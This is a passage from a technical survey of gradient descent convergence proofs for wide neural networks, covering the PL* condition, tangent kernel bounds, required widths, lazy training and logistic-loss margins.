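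But a single neuron cannot fit 100 arbitrary targets, so the loss can fall at every step without approaching zero. Adding up the guaranteed decreases shows only that the gradient becomes small. For the network with 10,000 neurons and η = 1/β, the smallest squared gradient norm in the first T steps is at most about 10,000/T. Gradient descent could be approaching a point where the gradient is zero but the loss is still large. Mu and Klabjan prove this weaker kind of guarantee for much more general networks, giving a rate at which gradient descent approaches a point with zero gradient, without any condition on the width, depth, data or initial weights.

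### A lower bound on the gradient

To show that the loss goes to zero, we need to rule out points where the gradient is small but the loss is not. The PL* condition does this. It holds in a region if, for some μ > 0 and all weights w in the region,

½‖∇L(w)‖² ≥ μL(w).

Some papers leave out the factor ½, which doubles the value of μ for the same loss. The PL condition is named after Polyak and Łojasiewicz, and *From Sublinear to Linear* (2025) traces the original version to a 1963 paper by Polyak. That version has the gap between the loss and its minimum on the right-hand side, while the starred version has the loss itself, so within the region the gradient can vanish only where the loss is zero.

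Belkin (2021) notes in *Fit without fear* that training problems with more weights than data often satisfy a PL condition even though they are not convex.

For the squared loss, the tangent kernel's lower bound on the gradient gives PL*, with μ equal to any positive lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of K over the region. Liu and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If K is singular at some point, then for some targets the residual vector there is non-zero but K maps it to zero, so the gradient vanishes while the loss is positive. PL* can therefore hold for arbitrary targets only where K is non-singular.

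### From a small Hessian to zero loss

The main theorem combines the upper and lower bounds in a ball of radius R around the initial weights. Let G and h be upper bounds, over this ball, on ‖J‖ and on the norm of every ∇²fᵢ, respectively. In this section, λ0 is the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel K at the initial weights, not of its infinite-width limit.

The first step is to show that the kernel barely changes. Each row of J is the gradient of one output, so it changes by at most hR within the ball. For all n rows together, the change in J is at most √n·hR. Since K = JJᵀ contains J twice, K changes by at most 2G√n·hR. The smallest eigenvalue cannot fall by more than this, so it stays at or above μ if

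h ≤ (λ0 − μ) / (2G√n R).

Under this condition, PL* holds with constant μ in the whole ball.

Next, the Hessian split bounds the curvature by β = G² + √n·h‖r(0)‖, as long as the residuals are no larger than at the start. With a step size of at most 1/β, the descent lemma guarantees a decrease of at least (η/2)‖∇L‖², and PL* turns this into a fixed fraction of the loss:

L(w − η∇L(w)) ≤ L(w) − (η/2)‖∇L(w)‖² ≤ (1 − ημ)L(w).

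It remains to show that the weights stay in the ball. Step t has length at most ηG‖r(t)‖, and the residual norm shrinks at least as fast as (1 − ημ)^(t/2). Adding up the geometric series gives a total distance of at most

R = 2G‖r(0)‖/μ.

With this radius, the same induction that Du and colleagues used completes the argument. The ball contains the line segment between any two of its points, so the curvature bound holds along each entire step.

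Liu and colleagues state the resulting theorem as follows, in this notation. If PL* holds with constant μ in the ball of radius 2G‖r(0)‖/μ and the step size is at most 1/(G² + √n·h‖r(0)‖), then gradient descent stays in the ball and

L(w(t)) ≤ (1 − ημ)ᵗ L(w(0)).

Because the path has finite length, the weights converge to a point in the ball where the loss is zero. The theorem therefore does not require assuming that such a point exists.

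The permitted step size is also much larger than in the ReLU theorem. For inputs of length 1 and an activation with slope at most 1, G² is at most n, so the limit is close to 1/n in a wide network. Du and colleagues' limit was a constant times λ0/n².

The radius depends on μ, and so does the condition on h. Substituting the radius into that condition gives

h ≤ μ(λ0 − μ) / (4G²√n ‖r(0)‖).

The right-hand side is largest at μ = λ0/2. Since h shrinks like 1/√m and the other quantities stay bounded, every sufficiently wide network with λ0 bounded away from zero satisfies the condition.

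A nearly constant kernel is sufficient for this proof, but not necessary for convergence. If we apply a non-linear function φ to the output of a wide network, the resulting network's Hessian is no longer small, and its kernel changes during training. But the new kernel is the old one with row i and column i each multiplied by φ′ at output i. If |φ′| is at least ρ at all the outputs that occur, the new kernel's smallest eigenvalue is at least ρ² times the old one's, so PL* still holds. The larger second derivatives reduce the permitted step size by a factor that does not depend on the width.

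Liu and colleagues also weaken PL* for models that cannot fit their data exactly, requiring the inequality only where the loss is at least some ε > 0. Gradient descent then reaches a loss below ε at the same geometric rate, but the theorem does not cover what happens afterwards. They conjecture that many large models trained on very large datasets behave this way until training stops.

*Large-Time Analysis of the Langevin Dynamics for Energies Fulfilling Polyak-Łojasiewicz Conditions* (2025) applies the local PL inequality to Langevin dynamics, a continuous-time version of gradient descent with added random noise. Its analysis of neural networks covers a finite time interval.

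### The width that the tanh network needs

We can now calculate how wide the tanh network must be for this theorem to guarantee zero loss. Suppose, for illustration, that λ0 = 0.1, and take the best choice, μ = 0.05. With G = 10 and an initial residual norm of 10, the radius is

R = 2 × 10 × 10 / 0.05 = 4,000.

The second derivatives must then satisfy

h ≤ 0.05 / (2 × 10 × 10 × 4,000) = 6.25 × 10⁻⁸.

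Since h is 0.77/√m, the width must be at least about 1.5 × 10¹⁴. At that width, a step size of about 0.01 multiplies the loss by at most 0.9995 per step, so about 28,000 steps reduce it by a factor of a million. The typical neuron moves at most about 0.0003 over all of training.

With 10,000 neurons, the residual term already contributed less than 1% of the curvature bound, so a wider network could hardly improve the step size. The theorem needs 15 billion times as many neurons to ensure that the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel does not fall by more than 0.05 anywhere within a distance of 4,000. The lower bound on the gradient requires this width, but making the loss fall at each step does not, because it takes only upper bounds on the derivatives.

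A width of 1.5 × 10¹⁴ is sufficient, but a network with 10,000 neurons might also reach zero loss. The proof is loose in at least one respect, because it controls the kernel out to a distance of 4,000 when the nearest solution could be as close as ‖r(0)‖/G = 1.

### Working with the Jacobian's singular values

A better estimate of the distance greatly reduces the required width. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi, in *Towards moderate overparameterization*, state their conditions in terms of the Jacobian itself. The singular values of J are the square roots of the eigenvalues of K. The theorem assumes that, within a ball around the initial weights,

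- every singular value of J lies between α and G, with α > 0;
- J changes by at most M times the distance moved.

The radius of the ball is 4‖r(0)‖/α, and the step size can be at most 1/(2G²), or that value multiplied by α²/(M‖r(0)‖) if this ratio is below 1. The theorem then guarantees that

‖r(t)‖² ≤ (1 − ηα²/2)ᵗ ‖r(0)‖² and (α/4)‖w(t) − w(0)‖ + ‖r(t)‖ ≤ ‖r(0)‖.

The second inequality limits how far the weights can move, because the residual norm must fall by at least α/4 for each unit of distance from the start and cannot fall below zero.

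A short calculation shows why such a trade-off holds. If the step size η is at most 1/β, then by the descent lemma one step lowers ‖r‖² by at least η‖∇L‖², and so lowers ‖r‖ by at least η‖∇L‖²/(2‖r‖). Since ‖∇L‖ is at least α‖r‖, this decrease in ‖r‖ is at least α/2 times the step length, η‖∇L‖. Liu and colleagues' proof instead combines the longest possible steps, which occur when the residuals align with the singular vector for the largest singular value, with the slowest possible decrease, which occurs when they align with the one for the smallest. These cannot occur together, because a long step also lowers the loss by a large amount.

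The lower bound α must hold throughout the ball, and a condition at the initial weights guarantees this. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi assume that the smallest singular value of J is initially at least 2α and that 4M‖r(0)‖ ≤ α². Within the ball, J then changes by at most 4M‖r(0)‖/α ≤ α, so its smallest singular value stays at or above α.

In the tanh example, the smallest singular value at the start is √0.1, or about 0.316, so α is 0.158 and the radius is about 253. The condition on M becomes

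M ≤ 0.025 / (4 × 10) = 0.000625.

For this network, M is at most 0.77‖X‖/√m, where X is the matrix with the inputs as its rows. For 100 inputs of length 1, ‖X‖ is at most 10, so a width of about 1.5 × 10⁸ is enough, a million times less than before. The radius is 16 times smaller, and the Jacobian may change by 63 times as much within it. Together these relax the condition on the second derivatives by a factor of 1,000, and the required width falls by the square of that factor. However, at the largest permitted step sizes, the guaranteed convergence rate per step is an eighth of the rate in Liu and colleagues' theorem.

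The required width can be even smaller for some data. The norm ‖X‖ equals 10 only if all the inputs lie along the same line. For 100 random inputs in 100 dimensions, ‖X‖ is about 2, and if λ0 were still 0.1, the required width would be about 6 million.

Oymak and Soltanolkotabi also derive a version of their theorem whose conditions are easy to compute from the data. This version replaces the kernel's smallest eigenvalue with a lower bound that contains the average of gσ′(g) for a standard normal variable g. For tanh, this average is zero by symmetry, so this version gives no guarantee, but the version that keeps the eigenvalue still applies.

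### Restricted strong convexity

Both of these proofs need the Jacobian to have no very small singular values, so that the network can correct every possible pattern of training errors. Banerjee, Cisneros-Velarde and colleagues (2022), in *Restricted Strong Convexity of Deep Learning Models with Smooth Activations*, replace this with a condition on a single vector, the average gradient of the outputs:

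ḡ = (1/n) Σ ∇fᵢ.

They use the average loss (1/n) Σ rᵢ², without the factor ½. Its Gauss–Newton curvature along a unit direction d is (2/n) Σ (∇fᵢ·d)². The average of the squares is at least the square of the average, so this curvature is at least 2(ḡ·d)². If the absolute cosine of the angle between d and ḡ is at least κ, the curvature is at least 2κ²‖ḡ‖². The remainder of the Hessian is of order 1/√m in a wide network. Along all such directions, the loss therefore curves upwards by at least

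2κ²‖ḡ‖² − C/√m,

where C depends on the depth, the data and the size of the region. When this number is positive, the loss satisfies restricted strong convexity: it lies above a quadratic with positive curvature in these directions, though not in all directions.

This leads to a weaker PL condition, which compares the squared gradient with the gap between the current loss and the lowest loss available in the restricted directions. Together with the descent lemma, it guarantees that the loss decreases at every step if the step size is below 2/β. Banerjee and colleagues prove that the loss approaches its lowest value in a large ball around the initial weights, and that each step reduces the excess loss by some fraction. That lowest value need not be zero. The fraction depends partly on the share of the possible improvement that lies in the restricted directions. They prove that this share is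 positive, but not that it stays above a fixed level, which a geometric rate would require.

The ball is much larger than in the earlier proofs. It limits how much each hidden layer's weight matrix may change in spectral norm, and this limit can be almost √m. The spectral norm is the most by which a matrix can stretch a vector. Random initial weight matrices have norms of order √m, so the weights may change by an amount comparable to their initial size. If the initial weights are small enough that no layer can amplify its input anywhere in the ball, the Hessian is still of order 1/√m, with a constant that grows only polynomially with depth. In Liu and colleagues' bound, the constant was the radius raised to a power that grew with depth.

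With tanh, small initial weights also make the condition on ḡ harder to satisfy in deep networks, because they at least halve the typical size of the signal at every hidden layer, which makes the gradients smaller. Banerjee and colleagues also assume that the weights stay in the ball during training. They argue informally that small enough steps ensure this, but training with smaller steps takes proportionally more of them, so the step size alone does not limit how far the weights move.

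The tangent kernel condition requires Σ vᵢ∇fᵢ to be bounded away from zero for every unit vector v, while the condition on ḡ concerns only the vector with equal entries 1/√n. If m is at least of order n², the kernel condition implies the condition on ḡ. The converse is false, because two identical inputs make the kernel singular but ḡ may still be large. The condition on ḡ fails when the output gradients cancel. In the tanh network, the gradients for x and −x are opposites, so if every input came with its negative, ḡ would be zero and the kernel would be singular.

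Banerjee and colleagues measured ‖ḡ‖ in three-layer tanh networks trained by full-batch gradient descent on 512 images from CIFAR-10, MNIST or Fashion-MNIST. Training stopped when the loss fell below 0.001 or after 3,000 steps. On CIFAR-10, ‖ḡ‖ settled at a constant level for every width they tried. On all three datasets, its minimum during training was larger in wider networks. These results suggest that the output gradients do not cancel in practice, but the researchers did not compare ‖ḡ‖ with the threshold in the theorem. They also chose the learning rate to keep the networks in the nearly linear regime, where the kernel condition is most likely to hold too. The experiments therefore do not test the cases where the new condition would be most useful, such as networks with fewer neurons per layer than training examples.

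## How wide the proofs need networks to be, and whether real training stays in that regime

The convergence proofs for wide networks require the tangent kernel to stay well away from singular as the weights move throughout training. Most ensure this by assuming the network is so wide that the kernel barely changes. These theorems explain ordinary training only if realistic networks are as wide as the proofs require, or if the kernels of narrower networks also stay nearly constant.

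### Counting neurons and counting weights

A two-layer network with m neurons and d-dimensional inputs has about md weights, while a deep network with D weight matrices has about Dm². Requiring the width to exceed a given value is therefore much more demanding than requiring the total number of weights to exceed it.

For two-layer ReLU networks, Song and Yang (2019), in *Over-parametrization for Learning and Generalization in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, used sharper probability bounds to reduce the width needed in Du and colleagues' proof from n⁶ to n⁴. The width falls further, to about n², if the inputs are close to orthogonal, which for random inputs means an input dimension of at least order n.

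For deep ReLU networks, Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2018), in *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization*, proved that training converges when the width is polynomial in n, the depth D and 1/φ, where φ is the smallest distance between two inputs. They replace the descent lemma with semi-smoothness, an inequality with an extra term that is proportional to the length of the step and matters less as the network gets wider. They did not try to make the polynomial small. Zou and Gu (2019), in *An Improved Analysis of Training Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks*, give the width required by that proof as n²⁴D¹²/φ⁸ and reduce it to n⁸D¹²/φ⁴.

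*Subquadratic Overparameterization for Shallow Neural Networks* (Song, Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues, 2021) lists these two deep bounds as total numbers of parameters. But Zou and Gu's bound is on the number of neurons per hidden layer, so the number of weights is roughly the square of that. Song and colleagues need only about n^1.5 weights in total, for two-layer networks with smooth activations and both layers trained. They assume that the output weights stay bounded during training and that the vector of all n targets has length at most 1. Without the assumption on the output weights, the requirement rises to n^(5/3), according to *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues, 2026).

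The table omits constants and logarithms. Its last column also sets λ0 and φ to 1, D to 10, n to 50,000 and d to 3,072. These values of n and d are the number and size of CIFAR-10's training images.

| Result | Network | Assumptions | Width | Total weights | Width at n = 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | ReLU, two layers | no parallel inputs | n⁶/λ0⁴ | n⁶d/λ0⁴ | 1.6 × 10²⁸ |
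| Song and Yang | ReLU, two layers | no parallel inputs | n⁴/λ0⁴ | n⁴d/λ0⁴ | 6 × 10¹⁸ |
| Song and Yang | ReLU, two layers | nearly orthogonal inputs | n²/λ0⁴ | n²d/λ0⁴ | 2.5 × 10⁹, but needs larger d |
| Dana and colleagues | ReLU, two layers | nearly orthogonal inputs, d of order n² if random | log n | n² log n | 11, but needs larger d |
| Allen-Zhu and colleagues | ReLU, deep | inputs at least φ apart | n²⁴D¹²/φ⁸ | n⁴⁸D²⁵/φ¹⁶ | 6 × 10¹²⁴ |
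| Zou and Gu | ReLU, deep | inputs at least φ apart | n⁸D¹²/φ⁴ | n¹⁶D²⁵/φ⁸ | 4 × 10⁴⁹ |
| Song and colleagues | smooth, two layers | random-like inputs, bounded output weights | n^1.5/d | n^1.5 | 3,600 |
| Tsipory and colleagues | smooth, two layers | separable inputs, noisy training | n² | n²d | 2.5 × 10⁹ |
| Tsipory and colleagues | smooth, deep | separable inputs, noisy training | n³ | Dn⁶ | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ |

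Among the bounds that could apply to inputs of this size, only the bound for smooth two-layer networks gives a width that people use in practice. It corresponds to about 11 million weights, and the n^(5/3) version to about 22,000 neurons. These figures cannot establish that a particular network is wide enough, because the theorem's constants are unknown and images are not random vectors. For deep networks without noise, Tsipory and colleagues put the best earlier requirement at n², or 2.5 billion neurons per layer.

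Setting λ0 to 1 understates the required width, because λ0 tends to shrink as more examples are packed closer together. Zou and Gu prove that λ0 is at least of order φ/n². If no better lower bound is known for the data, Du and colleagues' width becomes n¹⁴/φ⁴ and Song and Yang's general bound becomes n¹²/φ⁴. Zou and Gu's two-layer bound, n⁸/φ⁴, is then the smallest of the three, although its power of n is larger than the n⁶ in the table.

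Some of the required width comes from loose estimates in the proofs. In *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory*, Zhu (2026) wrote a convergence proof for two-layer tanh networks in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and found a loose bound on how far the initial kernel differs from its average. A better estimate of the variance reduced the width needed for that step by a factor of 36 to 121 in numerical tests. Song and Yang ask, as an open problem, whether ReLU networks need only about n neurons, or even about n weights.

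### Lazy training without width

A network can also behave almost linearly without being wide. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, compare how fast the loss falls with how fast the Jacobian changes. Let M be the most that J can change per unit of distance near the initial weights. A small gradient step lowers the loss by a fraction of about η‖∇L‖²/L and changes the Jacobian by a fraction of at most ηM‖∇L‖/‖J‖. Training is lazy if the loss falls much faster than the Jacobian changes. If we approximate ‖∇L‖ by ‖J‖‖r‖, this condition becomes

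κ = ‖r(0)‖ · M / ‖J‖² ≪ 1.

In the Hessian split, the Gauss–Newton term has norm ‖J‖², and the remainder, which comes from the network's own second derivatives, has norm at most ‖r(0)‖M. The sharpness at the start of training is therefore at most (1 + κ)‖J‖², and when κ is small, these second derivatives contribute little to the curvature of the loss.

Multiplying the network's output by a constant c multiplies both J and M by c, so the ratio M/‖J‖² falls like 1/c. If the initial output is zero, the initial residuals do not depend on c, so κ also falls like 1/c. For example, a model with two weights could have output c(uv − 1), target 1 and initial weights u = v = 1. Gradient descent with small steps keeps u and v equal and stops when uv = 1 + 1/c. The weights and the Jacobian each grow by 41% when c = 1, but by only 0.5% when c = 100. The sharpness grows like c², so the step size must shrink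 like 1/c². Chizat and colleagues divide the loss by c² to compensate.

For two-layer networks with a factor c(m) in front of the sum over neurons, Chizat and colleagues show that κ is on average at most of order

1/√m + 1/(m·c(m)),

provided that each neuron's initial output averages to zero. With c(m) = 1/√m, the scaling in Du and colleagues' theorem, both terms vanish as the network grows. With c(m) = 1/m, the second term stays at 1, so wide networks need not be lazy.

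Liu and colleagues object that rescaling does not explain why ordinary wide networks are nearly linear. If the initial output is zero, multiplying the model by c is equivalent to dividing the targets by c, which nobody does in practice. In standard wide networks the initial residuals stay of order 1, and κ is small because the second derivatives shrink with width.

### Wide networks that are not nearly linear

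Liu and colleagues point out that the tangent kernel is exactly constant only if the network's outputs are linear in the weights. A non-linear output or a narrow layer prevents even near-linearity, however wide the rest of the network is.

For example, suppose a wide network g feeds into a single linear unit, and one trained weight v multiplies that unit's value to give the output v·g(w). The mixed second derivative of the output with respect to v and w is ∇g. Its length is of order 1 however wide g is, so a change in v changes the Jacobian by a comparable amount.

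The 1/m scaling avoids near-linearity without changing the architecture. Each of the m neurons contributes a gradient of order 1/m, so the squared length of the whole gradient is also of order 1/m. The second derivatives are of order 1/m too, so the ratio M/‖J‖² does not shrink with width. To change the output by a fixed amount, the weights must move a total distance of order √m, or order 1 per neuron. The hidden units can then learn new features of the data. However, Tsipory and colleagues note that convergence guarantees at finite width remain limited for this scaling, and that training can freeze in networks with more than two or three layers.

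### What trained networks do

Chizat and colleagues tested whether lazy training could account for the performance of real networks. In one experiment, they trained a student network with 50 ReLU neurons to match a teacher network with three neurons, using 1,000 random inputs in 100 dimensions. They symmetrized the initial weights so that the student's output started at zero. Over ten runs at each setting, the test loss rose as they increased the size of the initial weights, then levelled off at the loss of the linearised model. In a two-dimensional version with 20 neurons and 15 inputs, the training loss fell to nearly zero with both small and large initial weights, but the neurons turned towards the teacher's directions only when the initial weights were small.

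They then trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10. With VGG-11, a convolutional network with 11 layers, they multiplied the output by factors from 1 to 10 million. Accuracy dropped and then levelled off as the factor grew. They also widened VGG-11 eightfold and ResNet-18, a residual network, sevenfold, and compared normal training with a factor of 10 million:

| Network | Training | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
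|---|---|---|---|
| Wide VGG-11 | normal | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| Wide VGG-11 | lazy | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| Wide ResNet-18 | normal | 99.4% | 91.0% |
| Wide ResNet-18 | lazy | 55.0% | 56.7% |

The ReLU units in the lazy networks kept their initial activation patterns, which confirms that these networks were effectively linear. Their low training accuracy matters most here because the convergence theorems guarantee zero training loss. Chizat and colleagues attribute it to poor conditioning, meaning that the error shrinks extremely slowly in some directions of the linearised model. When the kernel has small eigenvalues, a guaranteed geometric rate can be too slow to be useful in practice. *Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime* (2026) also starts from a mismatch between the standard rate and real training curves, and seeks a tighter bound.

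Ordinary training also tends to leave the region that the theorems cover, as Allen-Zhu and colleagues acknowledge for their own result. They trained VGG-19 on CIFAR-10 with stochastic gradient descent and plotted the loss around the current weights at six points between epochs 5 and 160. At each point, moving against the gradient still lowered the loss substantially, even though the theorem no longer guaranteed it.

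In 2026, Tsipory and colleagues tracked the Jacobian of a two-layer network trained without noise and with random noise added to the weights at three levels. With noise, the Jacobian's direction changed substantially from initialization. Yet the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of inner products between the hidden layer's outputs stayed above zero in every run, so a kernel can change a great deal without becoming singular.

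We can't tell from a training loss of zero whether a network trained lazily. Song and colleagues trained two-layer networks on MNIST images to imitate a trained teacher network. They varied the size of the initial output weights while keeping the product of the two layers' weight scales fixed. The networks reached zero training error at every setting, but test error fell as the output weights grew relative to the hidden ones. Their upper bound on the distance from linearised training goes to zero when the hidden weights dominate and to infinity when the output weights do. Because this is only an upper bound, the networks with better test error may still have trained lazily.

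### Convergence without a constant kernel

A proof of convergence needs a lower bound on the gradient, and a nearly constant kernel is only one way to get it. Chatterjee (2026), in *Convergence of gradient descent for deep neural networks*, gives a criterion that does not mention the kernel or the width. In the notation of the PL* condition, suppose that ½‖∇L‖² ≥ μL within distance R of the initial weights. The criterion is

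‖r(0)‖² < μR².

The criterion comes from bounding the length of the gradient flow path. Along the path, √L falls at a rate of ‖∇L‖/(2√L) per unit of distance, which is at least √(μ/2). Since √L cannot fall below zero, the path is at most √(2L(w0)/μ) = ‖r(0)‖/√μ long. The criterion ensures that this is less than R, so the weights never leave the ball and the loss goes to zero.

For gradient descent, Chatterjee uses a second-order Taylor expansion. Each step must be shorter than R, which keeps the segment between consecutive iterates within 2R of the starting point. If β bounds the Hessian norm in that region, the step size η can be up to 2ε/β, for any positive ε below 1 − ‖r(0)‖/(R√μ). By the descent lemma, each step then lowers the loss by at least a fraction 2(1 − ε)ημ.

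The kernel can change a great deal even when this criterion holds. For example, the two-weight loss ½(uv − 1)² has kernel u² + v². At the starting point u = v = 1.4, the squared residual is 0.92. Within distance 0.99 of that point, the kernel is at least 0.98, so μR² is 0.96, which is more than the squared residual, and the criterion holds. Gradient descent with small enough steps converges to u = v = 1, and the kernel falls from 3.92 to 2.

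The criterion also improves on earlier estimates for wide networks. In the tanh example with 100 inputs, its radius is a quarter of the radius in Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's theorem for the same lower bound on the singular values. This allows the Jacobian to change four times as fast, so about 10 million neurons are enough, compared with 150 million under their theorem.

Chatterjee applies the criterion to deep networks of any fixed width with smooth, strictly increasing activations. The inputs must be linearly independent, so there can be no more examples than input dimensions. CIFAR-10 fails this condition because it has 50,000 images of 3,072 numbers each. The initialisation is also unusual. The first layer's weights and all biases are zero, the later hidden weights are positive, and the output weights are positive and large. Positive weights prevent the gradients from cancelling between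 layers. Large output weights raise the kernel's eigenvalues without changing the initial loss, because the initial output is zero. This resembles the rescaling that produces lazy training. In a two-layer network, κ falls in inverse proportion to the size of the output weights. The theorem shows that convergence does not require great width, but its networks may still be nearly linear.

Zhou, Ge and Jin (2021), in *A Local Convergence Theory for Mildly Over-Parameterized Two-Layer Neural Network*, prove convergence for networks whose neurons do move. A student network learns to match a teacher network with k neurons, and the student needs only k neurons, though it can have more. Both networks use the absolute value as their activation, the inputs are Gaussian, and the loss is averaged over all possible inputs. Once the loss is below a threshold that does not depend on the student's width,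 gradient descent drives the loss to zero and every student neuron lines up with a teacher neuron.

Extra neurons make the loss flatter near a solution. If a single student neuron is at a small angle δ to a single teacher neuron, the loss is of order δ². With two student neurons on opposite sides of the teacher, their errors partly cancel and the loss can be of order δ³. The PL condition fails in such settings, so Zhou and colleagues prove a weaker bound, ‖∇L‖ ≥ gL for some constant g > 0. When the loss is small, this bound allows a much smaller gradient than PL does, since PL requires the gradient norm to be at least proportional to √L.

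The absolute value has a kink, so they also need a substitute for smoothness. Suppose a neuron's weight vector w changes by a small vector u. The linear estimate fails only for inputs close to the kink, which make up a fraction of about ‖u‖/‖w‖ of all inputs, and its error on those is at most of order ‖w‖‖u‖. The root-mean-square error is therefore of order ‖w‖^(1/2)‖u‖^(3/2). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its effect on the loss is at most √L times that, plus a term of order ‖u‖². Averaging over the inputs therefore gives an error proportional to the 3/2 power of the step length, whereas the error for ReLU networks on a fixed dataset is proportional to the step length itself.

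This is just enough for a fixed step size to work. The predicted decrease is η‖∇L‖², while the new error is of order √L(η‖∇L‖)^(3/2). The ratio of the error to the decrease is of order √(ηL/‖∇L‖), which is at most √(η/g), so a small enough η keeps the error below the decrease at every loss level. Each step then lowers the loss by an amount proportional to ηg²L². Reaching a loss of ε takes on the order of 1/(ηg²ε) steps, far more than the log(1/ε) that PL would give.

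However, the initial loss must already be small. Zhou and colleagues show that random initialisation can achieve this, but the number of neurons needed then grows exponentially with the input dimension. Estimating the space spanned by the teacher's neurons first makes the number grow exponentially with k instead.

*Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (2026) requires only one wide block near the output, whose width grows in proportion to n. It proves that gradient descent converges to the neighbourhood of a point with zero gradient, where the loss may still be positive.

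Tsipory and colleagues use noise to keep the kernel well-conditioned while the weights move far from their initial values. They add a penalty on large weights, chosen so that without any data the noise would preserve the initial distribution of the weights. They show that events that are extremely unlikely at initialisation, such as a nearly singular kernel, remain unlikely throughout training. The noise prevents the expected loss from reaching zero, and reducing the noise lets the expected loss get closer to zero but requires a wider network. For two-layer networks, they prove that switching the noise off and continuing with gradient flow can bring the loss to zero with high probability, at a width of order n² and an input dimension well below √n.

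## Classification losses: curvature that shrinks with the loss

With the squared loss, a network can reach every target exactly. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, has no such end point. For two classes with labels yᵢ of +1 or −1, it is the logistic loss. The training loss, now an average over the examples, is

L(w) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(zᵢ), where ℓ(z) = log(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and zᵢ = yᵢf(w; xᵢ).

The network classifies example i correctly when the signed output zᵢ is positive. But ℓ(z) is positive for every finite z and approaches zero only as z goes to infinity. If a linear model separates the two classes, doubling its weights doubles every signed output and lowers the loss, so no finite weights minimise the loss.

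Taheri and Thrampoulidis (2023) point out in *Fast Convergence in Learning Two-Layer Neural Networks with Separable Data* that the PL* condition also fails, even for linear models. For a model with one weight w and output f = w, trained on one example with label +1, the loss and the size of its gradient are both close to e⁻ʷ when w is large. Half the squared gradient is then only about L/2 times the loss L. At a loss of 0.01, the PL* constant μ can be at most 0.005, and this limit goes to zero with the loss. Under gradient descent, the loss falls roughly like 1/(ηt) and the weight grows like log(ηt).

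The squared-loss proofs showed that the weights stay in a fixed ball by summing a geometric series of step lengths. With the logistic loss, the path of the weights has infinite length. Chatterji, Long and Bartlett (2021), in *When Does Gradient Descent with Logistic Loss Interpolate Using Deep Networks*, conclude that a Taylor expansion around the initial weights cannot stay accurate for a network of fixed width all the way to zero loss. It can still stay accurate for a long time, because the curvature of the logistic loss shrinks as training proceeds.

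### The self-bounding property

Let p = 1/(1 + eᶻ), which is the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. Then

ℓ′(z) = −p, ℓ″(z) = p(1 − p) and ℓ(z) = −log(1 − p).

Since 1 − p is at most 1, we have ℓ″ ≤ |ℓ′|. Since −log(1 − p) is at least p, we also have |ℓ′| ≤ ℓ. An example with a small loss therefore has a small slope and curvature. With more than two classes, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the outputs has norm at most twice the loss.

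The Hessian splits as it did for the squared loss:

∇²L = (1/n) Σ [ ℓ″(zᵢ)∇fᵢ∇fᵢᵀ + ℓ′(zᵢ)yᵢ∇²fᵢ ].

Let B bound the length of each output gradient ∇fᵢ and let h bound the norm of each ∇²fᵢ, which is of order 1/√m in a wide network. Then

‖∇²L‖ ≤ (B² + h) · (1/n) Σ |ℓ′(zᵢ)| ≤ (B² + h)L(w).

In the earlier tanh network with 10,000 neurons and fixed output weights, B is at most 1 and h is at most 0.0077. At a loss of 0.7, the sharpness is at most 0.705, so the descent lemma allows step sizes up to 2.8. At a loss of 0.01, it allows step sizes up to 198, about 70 times larger. Part of this increase arises because the sharpness bound is loose at a loss of 0.7. Since ℓ″ never exceeds ¼, the sharpness is at most 0.258 at any loss, which already allows a step size of 7.7. The limit of 198 is about 26 times larger than that.

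The bound holds along the whole step, by the same argument as for the squared loss. The limit on the step size, 2/((B² + h)L), grows as the loss L falls, but any step size below it still moves the weights by less than 2/B, because the gradient norm is at most BL.

Cohen and colleagues also observed sharpness falling late in training with cross-entropy.

### A margin in place of an eigenvalue

For classification, the lower bound on the gradient can come from a margin. Suppose that some unit vector u of weight changes satisfies

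yᵢ∇fᵢ · u ≥ γ for every example i.

Moving along u then pushes every output towards its label. The slope of the loss along u is at most −γ times the average of |ℓ′|, so ‖∇L‖ is at least γ times that average. Once the network classifies every example correctly, each p is at most ½ and the average of |ℓ′| is at least 0.72L, so ‖∇L‖ is at least 0.72γL.

With a fixed step size, each step lowers the loss by an amount proportional to ηγ²L², which gives a loss of order 1/(γ²ηT) after T steps. If the step size grows in proportion to 1/L, each step removes a fixed fraction of the loss, so the loss shrinks geometrically. Taheri and Thrampoulidis prove this rate for two-layer networks with the exponential loss e⁻ᶻ. Their proof requires linearly separable data, fixed output weights and an activation whose slope stays above a positive constant, which excludes tanh and smoothed versions of the ReLU. In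 experiments on synthetic data, *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) found that normalised gradient descent also converged faster with linear networks and multilayer ReLU networks.

The margin condition is weaker than requiring the tangent kernel's smallest eigenvalue to be positive. Squared-loss residuals can have any pattern of signs, so the network must be able to correct every pattern. With the logistic loss, the derivative for example i always has the sign opposite to yᵢ. *Gradient Descent can Learn Less Over-parameterized Two-layer Neural Networks on Classification Problems* (Nitanda, Chinot and Suzuki, 2019) shows that a margin guarantees a positive kernel only on vectors whose signs agree with the labels, and that this is enough. For example, if two identical inputs have the same label, the kernel is singular but a margin can still exist. If their labels differ,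 no margin exists.

### The proof of Nitanda, Chinot and Suzuki

Nitanda and colleagues train the hidden weights of a two-layer network with a smooth activation. The neurons start in pairs that cancel, so the initial output is zero and the initial loss is log 2, about 0.69. Let K₁ and K₂ bound the activation's first and second derivatives. With the usual output factor of 1/√m, a weight change d gives

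f(w + d) = f(w) + ∇f · d + q, with |q| ≤ K₂‖d‖²/√m.

They substitute this into a second expansion, which treats the loss as a function of the output. Its quadratic part is small because ℓ″ ≤ ¼, and q contributes little because |ℓ′| ≤ 1. The change in the loss therefore differs from ∇L · d by at most (K/2)‖d‖², where K = K₁² + 2K₂ + K₁²K₂². Setting d = −η∇L recovers the descent lemma with K in place of β. A direct bound on the Hessian gives a step size of up to 4/(K₁² + K₂), or about 2.3 for tanh.

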